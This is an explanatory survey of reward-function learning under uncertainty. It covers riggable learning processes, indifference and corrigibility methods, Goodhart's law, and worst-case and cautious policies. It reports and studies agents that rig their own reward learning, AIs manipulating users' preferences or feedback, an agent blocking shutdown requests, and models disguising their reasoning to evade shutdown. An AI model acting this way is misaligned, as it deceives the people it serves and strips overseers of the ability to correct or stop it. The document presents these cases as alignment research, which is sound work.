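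The best plan is to cook the pizzas, walk to the cooking lever and stop. It includes four turns that each lose 0.05, so it is worth 1 − 0.20 = 0.80. The walk to the lever earns nothing, but it makes the earlier cooking count in full. Stopping right after cooking would give 0.95 instead of 0.80 under the cooking reward function and −0.05 instead of −0.20 under the washing one. That is better under both, but its value under the formula is only 0.45 because the robot's credences would still be even.

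Suppose the robot has cooked the pizzas and returned to the centre. It has already earned 0.90 under the cooking reward function and −0.10 under the washing one. The table shows how its next steps affect the value of what it has already done.

| What it does next | Future reward | Past reward, by final credences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits the cooking lever and stops | −0.10 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
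| Washes the mud and stops | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Visits the washing lever, washes the mud and stops | 0.35 | −0.10 | 0.25 |

A robot that counted only future reward would rank these options in the opposite order.

When the learning process is unriggable, the agent can safely ignore the past. To see why, divide Gᵢ(H) into Gᵢ(h), the reward earned up to h, and the reward still to come. The past part of V(π | h) is

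Σ_H P(H | h, π) Σᵢ pᵢ(H) Gᵢ(h)

= Σᵢ Gᵢ(h) Σ_H P(H | h, π) pᵢ(H)

= Σᵢ Gᵢ(h) pᵢ(h)

The second line moves Gᵢ(h) out of the inner sum because later choices can't change it. The third uses conservation of expected evidence. The result is the same for every policy, so the agent can drop it. This is why the irrelevance criterion could leave out rewards from earlier turns. If the process is riggable, the third line doesn't follow, and the inner sum depends on the policy. For example, the robot's past is worth 0.90, 0.40 or −0.10, depending on its policy.

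The same argument applies to each future reward. If the process is unriggable, weighting a reward by the agent's credences when it arrives gives the same expected value as weighting it by the final credences. The agent can then use standard methods such as Q-learning, which adjust the estimated value of an action using the reward that immediately follows it. These methods fail for the robot with the levers because cooking counts as 0.45 when it happens and 0.95 after the robot has visited the cooking lever.

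### Other ways of counting the reward

Several simpler rules look reasonable but cause problems. If the robot counts only future reward, it begins with the plan worth 0.80, since at the start all its reward is in the future. Once it has cooked the pizzas, it no longer has a reason to visit the cooking lever. Washing the mud and then visiting the washing lever now looks as good to it as visiting the lever first, since each plan has a future reward of 0.35.

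If it washes first, the mud is also in the past by the time it finishes, so it stops without visiting either lever and ends with 0.60. If it visits the washing lever first, it carries out the rest of the plan, but its cooking no longer counts and it ends with 0.25. The robot changes its plan without receiving any new evidence, which a Bayesian agent with an unriggable learning process has no reason to do.

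A robot that foresaw this could constrain its later choices by washing the mud first, so that it would have no reason to switch to washing later. It would then visit the cooking lever and cook. This plan is worth 0.65, none of which comes from the washing.

Another rule scores future outcomes by the robot's present credences. Suppose each lever is in the same square as its task, so that cooking also makes the cooking reward function the correct one. The robot plans to do both tasks, for an expected reward of 0.60. After cooking, it becomes certain of the cooking reward function and stops without doing the other task. Its expected reward by its original credences is then only 0.45, although its reward under the cooking reward function is 0.95.

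With the levers back in their original places, a robot could instead score each step by its credences at that step. It visits the cooking lever, cooks, visits the washing lever and then washes. It counts 1 for the pizzas and 0.5 for the mud, minus 0.45 for nine turns, for a total of 1.05. This rule doesn't cause changes of plan, because it defines an ordinary reward for each step. But no single candidate reward function gives the robot 1.05. Its final reward function rewards only washing, and so gives it 0.05. If the robot did the two tasks in the opposite order, it would still score 1.05, but its final reward function would give it 0.55.

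### What unriggability guarantees

With an unriggable process, an agent that maximises V never chooses a policy that is certain to do worse than another under every candidate reward function. Suppose policy A is certain to return more than some number gᵢ under each Rᵢ, while policy B is certain to return less. Neither policy can change the expected credences, so replacing the returns with these numbers gives both policies the same weighted sum, Σ pᵢ(h) gᵢ. A is worth more than this sum and B is worth less, so the agent won't choose B.

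Riggable processes don't have this protection. Armstrong and colleagues prove that, for any riggable process, one can replace the reward functions with others so that the best policy is certain to do worse than an alternative under all of them. Their proof uses two actions that lead the agent to expect different reward functions. In a simple case, the first action makes R₁ the correct reward function and returns 1 under R₁ and −1 under R₂. The second makes R₂ correct and returns 2 under R₁ and 0 under R₂. The second action is better by 1 under both reward functions. But the agent evaluates each action with the reward function that action makes correct, so it compares 1 under R₁ with 0 under R₂ and takes the first.

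Whether a riggable agent will sacrifice reward in this way depends on which reward functions it is learning about and how much it must give up to influence the result, so the theorem doesn't imply that every such agent will.

Unriggability also doesn't prevent every kind of manipulation. In another of the paper's examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent is rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, the agent can reverse the rewards but not the sides, so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins. Each reward function still has a probability of 0.5, so the process is unriggable. But the agent has a strong reason to reverse the rewards, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

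Armstrong and colleagues also prove that every unriggable process is equivalent in expectation to an uninfluenceable one, given a large enough set of possible environments. The equivalent process may involve odd reward functions. When the parents answer independently, in one such process the correct reward function is 1.5 times the banker reward minus 0.5 times the doctor reward if both would say "banker", the reverse if both would say "doctor", and half of each if they would disagree. After hearing "banker" from either parent, the child averages the function for two "banker" answers with the one for disagreement, which gives exactly the banker reward function. The child behaves as before, but the equivalence doesn't show that it is learning what anyone wanted it to learn.

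*Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* points out that an unriggable but influenceable process is fragile. In the example, the process is unriggable only if the child thinks both parents are equally likely to say "banker". Suppose the child finds the mother's diary and raises its estimate of the probability that she will say "banker" from 0.5 to 0.8. Asking her is now worth 8.2 and asking the father 5.5, so the process is now riggable. If both answers had a common cause, such as an agreement between the parents, the diary would change both probabilities together and the child would still have no way to influence the result.

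Even an uninfluenceable process can teach the agent the wrong thing. Armstrong's *Reward function learning* describes a robot that can ask either an adult or an infant who answers at random. "Do what the adult wants" is uninfluenceable, but so are "do what the infant says" and "do the opposite of what the adult wants". A process that never learns anything is also uninfluenceable.

### Feedback from people

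Armstrong and colleagues think that a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while it is running. In a comment on *Reward function learning*, Armstrong explains why this is hard to avoid. When an AI asks someone about their preferences, the AI learns about those preferences, but the person may also discover what they prefer or form new preferences in response. He considers forming new preferences essential, because human preferences are often incomplete or contradictory, but it also gives the AI an opportunity to manipulate people.

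A commenter suggested that the AI should ask the questions with the highest value of information and update in a way that conserves expected evidence, so that it could never expect a series of questions to raise its credence in a particular hypothesis. Armstrong replied that this is his definition of an unriggable process. The problem arises when designers treat a person's answer as permission to do something and the AI already knows how to get that answer. The commenter's proposal would remove the incentive to get that answer if the AI's credences followed this rule, but the AI's questions could still change people by accident.

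*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines cases in which the preferences themselves change. In one example, an AI can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob would initially give exposure a reward of −100, but after one exposure he would give each further one 100. If the AI scores every turn by Bob's preferences at the time, it maximizes total reward by exposing him whenever there are more than two turns. This resembles the robot that visited one lever and then the other, except that the AI changes a person's preferences.

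Scoring everything by Bob's initial preferences would prevent this if he started out opposed to conspiracy theories. But if he already believed in them, the AI would keep exposing him to them, even if he would otherwise have changed his mind. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. Choosing between them is partly a moral question, because knowing more about Bob's mental state wouldn't settle which of his preferences should count.

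Some experimental evidence suggests that training can produce this kind of influence. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) reports that language models trained to get positive feedback from users can learn manipulative strategies aimed at particular users, and that standard evaluations may not detect them. A model can learn such strategies without holding explicit credences about what users want, as long as training reinforces behaviour that changes the feedback.

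Designers can also try to influence feedback. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), researchers tried to change how people compared examples of behaviour to fit the learning algorithm's assumptions. They encouraged some participants to judge an example by the reward it earned and others by how far it fell short of the best available behaviour. Their methods included training people to calculate these quantities and showing them information based on the true reward function. The researchers wanted to make learning more accurate, but an agent that controlled how people gave feedback could try something similar for its own benefit.

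### Fixing the learning process in advance

One remedy is to base the right reward function on what the agent would have learned under a fixed default policy, π₀. This turns any learning process into an uninfluenceable one:

P(Rᵢ | μ) = Σ_H P(H | π₀, μ) pᵢ(H)

The agent's actual policy doesn't appear in this formula. In an example from Armstrong and colleagues, an agent is told to maximise whatever reward function will be in an envelope in an hour. The agent could write that reward function itself. If it is told instead to maximise the reward function that would have been in the envelope had nobody switched it on, writing a new one achieves nothing. The gridworld's counterfactual agent works the same way, with "go to the mother" as its default policy.

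The designers have to choose a good default policy, since a default of going to the father would have made his answer the right one. Armstrong suggests using the policy of an agent that only learns and doesn't try to maximise anything, but says defining such an agent is still a challenge. The designers also have to define terms such as "asking" and "parent" precisely enough for the agent to apply them to the real world. If they later realise they chose the wrong default, their corrections won't count unless the process already allowed for them.

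### Correcting towards a default policy

Another method keeps the learning process but adjusts its result. After each action, the agent subtracts the mean reward function it would expect from that action and adds the one it would expect from the default, so no action can change the expected mean.

Suppose the mother is certain to say "banker", the father is equally likely to say either, and asking the mother is the default. The expected mean reward function is R_B after asking the mother and ½R_B + ½R_D after asking the father. So if the child asks the father, the correction adds ½R_B − ½R_D to the reward function the father names.

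| Whom the child asks | Answer | Corrected reward function | Value with rewards of 10 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother | "Banker" | R_B | 10 |
| Father | "Banker" | 1.5R_B − 0.5R_D | 14.5 |
| Father | "Doctor" | 0.5R_B + 0.5R_D | 5.5 |

Asking the father is now worth an average of 10, the same as asking the mother, so the child gains nothing by choosing one over the other. But if the father says "banker", the child ends up with a reward function that was not among the original candidates and that penalises success as a doctor. Armstrong and colleagues show that this can happen even if every original credence was between 0 and 1. The correction makes the process unriggable but doesn't ensure that anybody would endorse the final reward function.

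### Making the agent indifferent

*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes several ways to remove an agent's incentive to influence an event. Its example is a robot that gives wristbands to adults at a concert and later serves drinks to anyone wearing one. Half the visitors are adults, and judging age by appearance is right two thirds of the time. The robot loses 1 if it asks for identification. Staff check 1% of the visitors it hasn't asked, correct any mistake and penalise the robot by 1. Later, the robot earns 1 for serving someone with a wristband and loses 1 for serving someone without.

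If the robot gives wristbands only to people who look like adults, it expects a reward of about 0.50 per visitor. If it gives one to everybody, it expects 0.99, because it can sell more drinks. The wristband was supposed to indicate whom the robot should serve, but the robot has a reason to give one to everyone.

The designers could instead use a default policy again, and reward the robot for serving people who would have had a wristband if it had always checked identification. Or they could count drinks only in the 1% of cases where staff check someone's age, since the robot can't predict or control these checks. With either reward, Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that the robot will give wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are adults.

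They also propose a compensating reward for an agent that switches from one reward function, R, to another, R′. At the switch, the agent receives

C = V*(R) − V(R′)

where V*(R) is the most it could still have expected under R and V(R′) is what it now expects under R′. Adding C to its new prospects leaves it with V*(R), so until the switch it does best by acting as if R would continue. The wristband robot gains nothing by preparing for drink sales, since the compensation cancels the benefit. In the parent example, a child that would get 10 as a banker and 1 as a doctor would receive 9 when told to become a doctor.

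But the compensated child would expect 10 whichever parent it asked, so it would have no reason to seek out the one who knew more. Indifference removes the agent's incentive to manipulate the answer without giving it a reason to help its designers find the right answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke also note that the agent has no incentive to preserve the compensation, because deleting it wouldn't change the agent's expected reward. They suggest subtracting slightly less than all of V(R′), which should make the arrangement more stable.

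Hudson (2025) argues in *Corrigibility Transformation* that some earlier methods work only if the agent's model of the world leaves out the agent itself or the signals used to shut it down. To make an agent accept changes to its goal, the paper instead proposes letting it refuse an update without penalty, then rewarding each action by the value it would have if the agent refused, plus a small bonus, δ, for accepting. The agent considers only this immediate reward, so it has no reason to protect its future ability to pursue the original goal.

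In Hudson's example, an agent on its way to a target crosses a tile that may trigger a request to shut down. It can detour to press a button that blocks such requests. Suppose going straight to the target is worth 10 if the agent refuses to shut down and 5 if it accepts, while pressing the button first is worth 9 either way. If the designers ban refusals, the agent presses the button. If they reward it for accepting, it may go out of its way to trigger requests. Under Hudson's method, accepting is worth 10 + δ if the agent goes straight and 9 + δ if it presses the button first, so it goes straight to the target and shuts down if asked.

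The method worked in Hudson's gridworlds. In a test with language models, it also greatly reduced how often they disguised their written reasoning to avoid detection and shutdown, but this test used prompt instructions rather than training the models on the new goal. Hudson's proof requires that the original goal assigns no value to its own preservation, and that every other way of blocking updates has at least a small downside for the agent. Without that downside, the agent would have no reason not to block them.

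## Wrong priors, missing hypotheses and worst-case rules

An agent that has no influence over its learning process may still start from a bad mixture. The mixture may give the right reward function too little credence or omit it entirely. Researchers disagree about how much a broad mixture protects against these errors, and about whether a more cautious rule would serve the agent better than maximising the weighted sum.

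### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to fail once people make it a target. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of exam results, which reflect what students know until the incentive to do well is strong enough to make them cheat. In reinforcement learning, the measure is a proxy reward function that agrees only partly with the true one. As an agent gets better at maximising the proxy, its return under the true reward function may rise at first and then fall.

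To see how often this happens, the researchers generated small environments of several kinds, including grids and branching trees, and drew two random reward functions for each. They used one as the true reward and ten blends of the two as proxies. The true return eventually fell in 19.3% of the experiments. That figure depends on how the rewards were generated, so it isn't an estimate of how often a reward function written by careful designers would fail.

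Their explanation uses the fact that a policy's return is linear in how often it takes each action in each state. The possible frequencies form a solid with flat faces. An agent that improves its policy gradually moves through this solid in the direction that raises the proxy fastest, which usually raises the true return as well. When the agent reaches a face, it has to move along that face, and the new direction may lower the true return. The closer the two reward functions are, the less likely this is.

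### Armstrong's four conditions

The mean reward function of a mixture is also a single reward function, so an agent that maximises it could run into the same problem. Armstrong nevertheless concludes that we needn't unduly fear Goodhart effects if four conditions hold:

- The agent maximises the weighted sum over its hypotheses instead of following the most probable one.
- An ideal reward function is among the hypotheses, and nothing unfairly lowers its credence.
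- The designers have normalised the reward functions.
- If the ideal reward function has diminishing returns, the learning process includes this fact explicitly.

He argues that people fear Goodhart effects because they know something about their own preferences that they haven't put into the model. If they put it in, maximising the mixture should no longer produce results they dread.

Armstrong considers the second condition the hardest to ensure. Designers often rely on a few simple proxies that matched what they wanted in testing. When they do, the ideal reward function is usually missing from the agent's hypotheses. If it is present but has too little credence, he would try to raise that credence or, as a second-best option, force the agent to treat its hypotheses more evenly.

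### Demski's objections

Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher, once claimed that Bayesian reasoning overcomes one form of Goodhart's law, in which an agent picks the option with the highest estimate and that option predictably turns out worse than estimated. He withdrew the claim in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* and questioned several steps in the argument for mixtures.

His first objection is that if each candidate is a flawed proxy, a weighted average of them is probably another flawed proxy. It may withstand more optimisation before it fails, but he sees no reason to expect the failure to be much milder.

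Averaging helps less when the candidates share their mistakes. Suppose an agent has five equally likely candidates and only one of them misjudges a plan, overrating it by 10. The mean overrates the plan by only 2. But if none of the five penalizes injuring people in the maze, the mean doesn't either.

Demski's second objection is to the claim that maximising expected value is the best we can do once we have expressed our uncertainty as probabilities. He accepts this if the true reward function was drawn from the distribution we use, or if that distribution states our beliefs exactly. A prior programmed into a machine is unlikely to meet either condition. The world is also far more complicated than any distribution the agent can use, because the agent is only a small part of it.

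Bayesian guarantees often assume "realizability", which means that at least one hypothesis is true. If none is, an agent can keep updating by Bayes' rule and still repeatedly overestimate its returns. Demski would therefore like the agent to be calibrated, so that nobody could improve its estimates by systematically raising or lowering them. Even calibration wouldn't help much with extreme situations that the agent has rarely encountered.

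Armstrong replied that he defines the right reward function as the output of a specified process for working out a person's preferences, so a large enough set of hypotheses includes it by definition. He added that designers don't need to foresee every future problem if the process would identify each one as a problem when it arose. Demski said he might not have fully absorbed this point, but still preferred methods that don't assume the truth is in the set, partly because people don't exactly have a utility function.

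### When the right reward function has less than half the credence

Demski points out that a reward function's share of the credence sets the rate at which the agent will trade that reward for others. Giving the right reward function a reasonable share therefore doesn't guarantee that any part of the outcome will serve it.

Suppose returns range from 0 to 1 under every hypothesis, and the agent gives credence 0.40 to the right reward function and 0.06 to each of ten wrong ones. Plan A returns 1 under the right function and 0 under all the wrong ones, while plan B returns 0 under the right function and 1 under all the wrong ones. The expected return is 0.40 for A and 0.60 for B, so the agent chooses B. It therefore gets a return of 0 under the right function, even though it considers that function more than six times as probable as any other.

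A credence above one half guarantees something. Let w be the credence in the right reward function and v the return that the chosen plan earns under it. The chosen plan's total can't exceed wv + (1 − w). It also can't be less than w, because the agent could have chosen the best plan for the right reward function. Therefore

v ≥ 2 − 1/w

| Credence in the right reward function | Guaranteed share of its best return |
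|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.33 |
| 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.89 |

Demski expects that results will usually be better than this worst case, because plausible hypotheses tend to overlap. If they all fit the same evidence about what people want, it should be hard to satisfy most of them while completely failing another.

Armstrong replied that a credence below one half leads to total sacrifice only if the right reward function is roughly linear in resources. If that function falls steeply when something essential is lost, the agent has a strong reason to protect it. In the following example, the agent assigns a credence of only 0.05 to the right reward function, which gives −50 for losing something essential. The other hypotheses all agree with one another.

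| Plan | Right reward function (0.05) | Other hypotheses (0.95) | Expected return | After range normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sacrifice the essential thing | −50 | 1 | −1.55 | 0.950 |
| Protect it at a small cost | 0 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.971 |
| Serve only the right reward function | 1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.050 |

The agent protects the essential thing on both scales. But if protecting it lowered the return under the other hypotheses to 0.90, the agent would still protect it on the original scale but not after range normalisation, when protection would be worth only 0.904. Armstrong's third condition can therefore weaken the protection he expects from the fourth.

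Demski agreed that the argument needs a further assumption, but he preferred one about how the agent learns its hypotheses to one about resources. The hypotheses with substantial credence all generalise from the same data, which he thought was promising but probably not enough. Armstrong explained that he had used "resources" as shorthand for the idea that human preferences behave like a smooth minimum over several features, so that doing very badly on one spoils the whole outcome.

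A commenter gave an example in which overlap does help. An AI that mistook endorphins for all of human happiness might fill the universe with drugged rats. If it gave half its credence to another measure of happiness, it might prefer a life that people would recognise as happy, because such a life also involves endorphins and would score well on both measures. The commenter admitted that a bad enough set of measures would still lead to drugged rats.

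### When the right reward function is missing

If the right reward function isn't in the mixture, eliminating wrong hypotheses can make the agent very confident in whichever wrong candidate fits best. Suppose the designers want the agent to reach emergency exits, but it considers only "any door" and "any red object", each with credence 0.5. It shows them 100 pictures of objects and asks whether each would earn a reward. It assumes that they answer wrongly 10% of the time. Their answers match the door hypothesis 70 times and the red-object hypothesis 60 times. The ratio of the two likelihoods is

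(0.9⁷⁰ × 0.1³⁰) ÷ (0.9⁶⁰ × 0.1⁴⁰) = 9¹⁰

so the agent now considers the door hypothesis about 3.5 billion times as probable as the alternative. It will go to doors that lead nowhere, and it will see almost no value in asking further questions. The same thing can happen if the right hypothesis was in the mixture but a false report reduced its credence to zero.

Demski notes that the agent's beliefs can also keep oscillating when the evidence is inconsistent with every hypothesis. Each answer that separates the doors hypothesis from the red-objects hypothesis multiplies the odds by nine in favour of one of them. If such answers are equally likely to favour either hypothesis, one will typically be about ten answers ahead after 100 of them. The agent will then be nearly certain of that hypothesis, and it may later become just as certain of the other.

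One way to detect the problem is to check how well the leading hypothesis predicts the evidence. In the emergency-exit example, the agent expected about 10 wrong answers and found 30. If the door hypothesis and the assumed error rate were right, the probability of at least 30 wrong answers would be about one in 40 million. The posterior doesn't show this poor fit, because Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses with one another.

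The designers could also include a hypothesis called "none of these", which treats every answer as a coin toss. If its credence started at 0.01, it would rise to about 0.96 after the 100 answers. This hypothesis doesn't assign rewards to anything, so the agent couldn't plan for it in the usual way. But the agent could treat a high credence in it as a signal to stop and ask for help, or to look for new hypotheses.

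Neither method would have worked during Armstrong's training, because the missing hypothesis, "any emergency exit", would have predicted the same rewards as the six listed hypotheses if the red door was an emergency exit. An agent can detect a missing hypothesis only when it receives evidence that the missing hypothesis and the listed ones predict differently.

The agent may even lack the concepts needed to state the right hypothesis. In *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* (2021), Armstrong cites Stuart Russell's warning that a system will often push variables omitted from its objective to extreme values. If an AI's hypotheses refer only to world GDP and human survival, no combination of them will make it care about happiness. Armstrong accepts that Goodhart's law will always be a problem when key variables are missing, and is studying how an AI could add variables as its knowledge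 grows.

### Worst-case and regret rules in the maze

An agent that doesn't trust its credences could ignore them and choose the policy with the highest worst-case return across the hypotheses. In the numbered maze, this rule can't distinguish between policies. Every policy, even standing still, has a worst case of 0, because it earns 0 under the red-door hypotheses and returns are never negative.

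Irrelevant hypotheses like these don't affect an agent that maximises the weighted sum, but they can make all policies score the same under the worst-case rule. If we remove the red-door hypotheses by hand, the best worst-case score is about 0.81, which the agent gets by tossing a coin to decide which object to visit first and then visiting the other. But once it has visited both, the one-off hypotheses also give zero reward under every policy, so the rule again ranks all policies equally.

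Minimax regret avoids this problem. A policy's regret under a hypothesis is how far its return falls short of the best available return under that hypothesis. The agent chooses the policy whose largest regret across the hypotheses is smallest. An irrelevant hypothesis gives every policy a regret of zero, so it can't affect the choice.

Suppose the agent has visited both objects and is at the window, and the discount factor is 0.9. The expected returns in the last column use the original credences of 0.06 and 0.04.

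| Choice | Return under "any red object, each turn" | Return under "any door, each turn" | Largest regret | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at the window | 9 | 0 | 8.1 | 0.540 |
| Go to the door and stay | 0 | 8.1 | 9 | 0.324 |
| Stay with probability 0.526, otherwise go | 4.74 | 3.84 | 4.26 | 0.438 |

Under minimax regret, the agent should stay rather than go straight to the door if it can't randomise. If it can, the lottery in the last row is best. The agent would use the same lottery even if its credence in the door hypothesis were one in a million, because minimax regret doesn't depend on credences.

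Under minimax regret, the choice depends heavily on which hypotheses are on the list. Suppose we add one that rewards every turn at the starting position, and give it a credence of one in a billion. The weighted sum barely changes, but under minimax regret the agent should now spend more than a third of its discounted time there.

Minimax regret can also lead the agent to keep changing its plan. Without a lottery, it can reduce its largest regret to about 4.30 by staying at the window for seven more turns and then going to the door for good. But if it repeats the calculation each turn using only future returns, it will always plan to stay another seven turns and never leave. To avoid this, it has to commit to its original plan.

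Abdel Sadek and colleagues use minimax regret for a different purpose, to choose a policy that does well across many possible mazes. In an appendix, they too criticise the simpler worst-case rule, arguing that maximising the lowest expected return leaves an agent susceptible to goal misgeneralisation.

### Building caution into the mixture

The best worst-case policy is also the best policy for a Bayesian agent with the "least favourable" prior, the one that makes the agent's highest achievable expected return as low as possible. Eysenbach, Tyo and colleagues (2019) use this standard result from decision theory in *Reinforcement Learning with Unknown Reward Functions*.

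The paper illustrates this with a choice among 21 positions, numbered 0 to 20. The goal is equally likely to be at 0 or at any position from 11 to 20, and the agent loses the square of its distance from the goal. The goal's average position is about 14.1, so position 14 has the highest expected reward. Position 10 has the best worst case, because it is never more than ten steps from the goal. The paper gives 16 and 11 instead of 14 and 10, but those don't fit the rewards it defines. An agent would also choose position 10 if it gave half its credence to a goal at 0 and half to a goal at 20, so the worst-case rule has the same effect as ignoring the other nine goals. In the numbered maze, a least favourable prior puts all its weight on the red-door hypotheses, and every policy is then equally good.

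Armstrong uses a related argument against worst-case rules. Anyone who prefers such a rule should have a reason to think it will work better, and they can build that reason into the mixture, where the agent can weigh it against other considerations. If designers worry that maximising the weighted sum will cause a particular harm, they can ask how bad that harm is and how much they would give up to avoid it.

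He illustrates this with three kinds of variable. Some are simply good to have more of, some are necessary for anything else to have value, such as the existence of conscious minds, and some are disastrous if they become negative, such as wellbeing when it turns to suffering. The agent doesn't know which variables belong in each group. Suppose ten variables might be necessary but only two are. An agent that lets one of the ten fail has a 20% chance of losing everything that depended on it. An agent that maximizes the weighted sum would take this risk only if the rest of the value would rise by more than a quarter when the variable turned out to be unnecessary. An agent that considers only the worst case wouldn't take the risk for any gain.

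Armstrong thinks such strictness is usually a mistake, especially if very few of the candidates matter. It can also lead to reckless choices, because an agent that cares only about the worst case may give up almost everything else for a tiny chance of improving one variable that is already very negative. He acknowledges that people may be bad at building all their preferences into a mixture, in which case a crude worst-case rule could be safer. But he thinks the known failures of worst-case rules make this less likely.

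A commenter replied that the argument may fail when an opponent has chosen the true hypothesis. Suppose an opponent has put a landmine on one of two roads, and a driver has credence 0.6 that it is on the left one. A driver who maximises expected safety will always go right. An opponent who can predict this will mine the right-hand road and always succeed. If the driver tosses a coin, the opponent succeeds only half the time. The driver arrives at the coin toss by preparing for the worst placement, much as a worst-case rule would. A Bayesian driver who reasoned well about the opponent might reach credences of 0.5 and 0.5, but would then have no reason to prefer tossing a coin to always going left.

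Designers don't normally choose their goals to thwart the agent, so this argument for randomising doesn't apply directly to the maze. It could apply if someone were tampering with the evidence about the reward.

Demski also thinks randomising has a place, and mentions quantilisation as an example. A quantiliser starts with a trusted source of possible plans, ranks them by expected reward and chooses at random from the best fraction. If it uses the best tenth, no plan becomes more than ten times as likely as it was under the source. If one plan in a million is disastrous in a way the mixture misses, the quantiliser will choose such a plan at most once in 100,000 times. An agent that always takes the highest-ranked plan might choose one every time.

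Designers who were more certain about the reward could let the quantiliser choose from a smaller fraction. This appeals to Demski, who doubts that representing uncertainty explicitly makes unlimited optimisation safe, but he doesn't claim quantilisation is the final answer. In the numbered maze, a quantiliser choosing from the best third of the original six plans would pick evenly between the top two, with an expected value of 0.863 instead of 0.889. The red-door hypotheses wouldn't affect its choice, because they don't change the ranking.

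### Experiments with cautious policies

Karwowski and colleagues tested a worst-case method that doesn't need a list of hypotheses. Designers start with a proxy reward function and set a limit on how far the true reward function could differ from it, measured as an angle. Training stops before the return can fall according to any reward function within that limit. In the experiments, this prevented every Goodhart drop but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. If the true reward function lies outside the limit, the method may give no protection.

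In *Learning to Be Cautious*, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2025) tested a rule between the average and the worst case. They trained a collection of neural networks to predict rewards from the same examples, starting each network from different random values. The networks tend to agree about familiar situations and disagree about new ones, so the collection serves as an approximate mixture. The "k-of-N" method repeatedly draws N of these networks and improves the policy on the k that give it the lowest return. The agent maximises the average return when k equals N, and comes close to following a worst-case rule when k is 1 and N is large.

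In the first task, the agent saw a handwritten digit and earned 1 for naming it correctly and 0 for a wrong answer. It could instead earn a guaranteed 0.25 by choosing an eleventh action, which the researchers describe as asking for help. They then showed it clothes and letters, for which it had never received a reward. The table shows how often the most cautious agent, with k = 1 and N = 20, asked for help.

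| Images | One policy for the whole set | A separate policy for each image |
|---|---|---|
| Clothes | 29% | 89% |
| Letters | up to 6% | 68% |

With separate policies, the agent asked for help 46 times as often on clothes and 69 times as often on letters as agents that each trusted a single network. With one policy for the whole set, it had to consider which networks were worst on average over thousands of images, so disagreements about individual images mattered less. It asked for help with less than 2% of familiar digits. The letters it didn't ask about, such as "o" and "s", tended to look like digits.

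A second task had no action that was always safe. Correctly naming digit a earned a + 1, but wrongly choosing it lost (a + 2)/9, so higher digits offered larger gains and losses. On unfamiliar images, the more cautious agents chose lower digits. When the researchers added a help action that was useful only if a signal showed that help was available, these agents used it often when help was available and never otherwise.

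The agents needed enough training data to learn what was safe. In a version of the first task with random noise added to the rewards, choosing a smaller k didn't make agents trained on only 1% of the digit images more cautious, because their networks hadn't learned that asking for help gave a small but reliable reward. With 10% of the images, a smaller k increased caution even more than it did with the full set.

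In the last task, agents drove on a small grid where obstacles appeared only beside the road during training. The researchers then placed some obstacles on the road. Agents that maximised average reward almost always drove at full speed, as they had in training, while the more cautious agents slowed down and hit fewer obstacles. Some of the networks predicted that hitting an obstacle on the road would be as bad as hitting one beside it, and the cautious agents gave these networks more weight.

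Mohammedalamen and colleagues didn't define a true reward for the new situations, so they judged caution by the agents' behavior. The results show that an agent can learn to behave cautiously without being told which actions are safe, but not how much reward this gains or loses. The method also requires exact calculations for every state and assumes that the agent knows how its environment works. In a 2021 version of the paper, the researchers warn that whether a robust policy is cautious depends critically on the agent's beliefs.

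In the numbered maze, for example, the two red-door hypotheses have a combined credence of 0.40, so if the agent draws a set of 20 hypotheses at random, only about one set in 27,000 will include neither. In every other set, the lowest return is 0 whatever the agent does. The agent would get almost no guidance from this method unless it first removed the irrelevant hypotheses or used regret instead of return.

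*Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2026) applied the method to a simulated robot that waters plants but can't always see its reward. In one experiment, the robot saw its rewards only in the left half of a room. It correctly learned to water plants in both halves. But when the researchers put cacti in the right half, with a penalty for watering them that the robot never saw, it watered them about as often as the other plants.

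The researchers then used a garden where the robot could learn about both ordinary plants and cacti, but five unfamiliar kinds grew only in the half where it saw no rewards. A robot using a single reward model watered one of the unfamiliar kinds about four times per episode, more often than it watered ordinary plants in the half where it saw rewards. The researchers suggest that this kind looked like a "super-plant" because its numerical code was the exact opposite of a cactus's. Cautious policies based on 500 reward models watered it about a fifth as often, and watered ordinary plants 16% to 30% more often than the single-model robot.

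None of the robots ever watered two of the other unfamiliar kinds of plant, which would be a mistake if those plants needed water. The method can make a robot cautious only where its reward models disagree. All 500 models learned from the same data, so they could all wrongly predict a reward for watering some new plant, and the cautious robot would then water it too.
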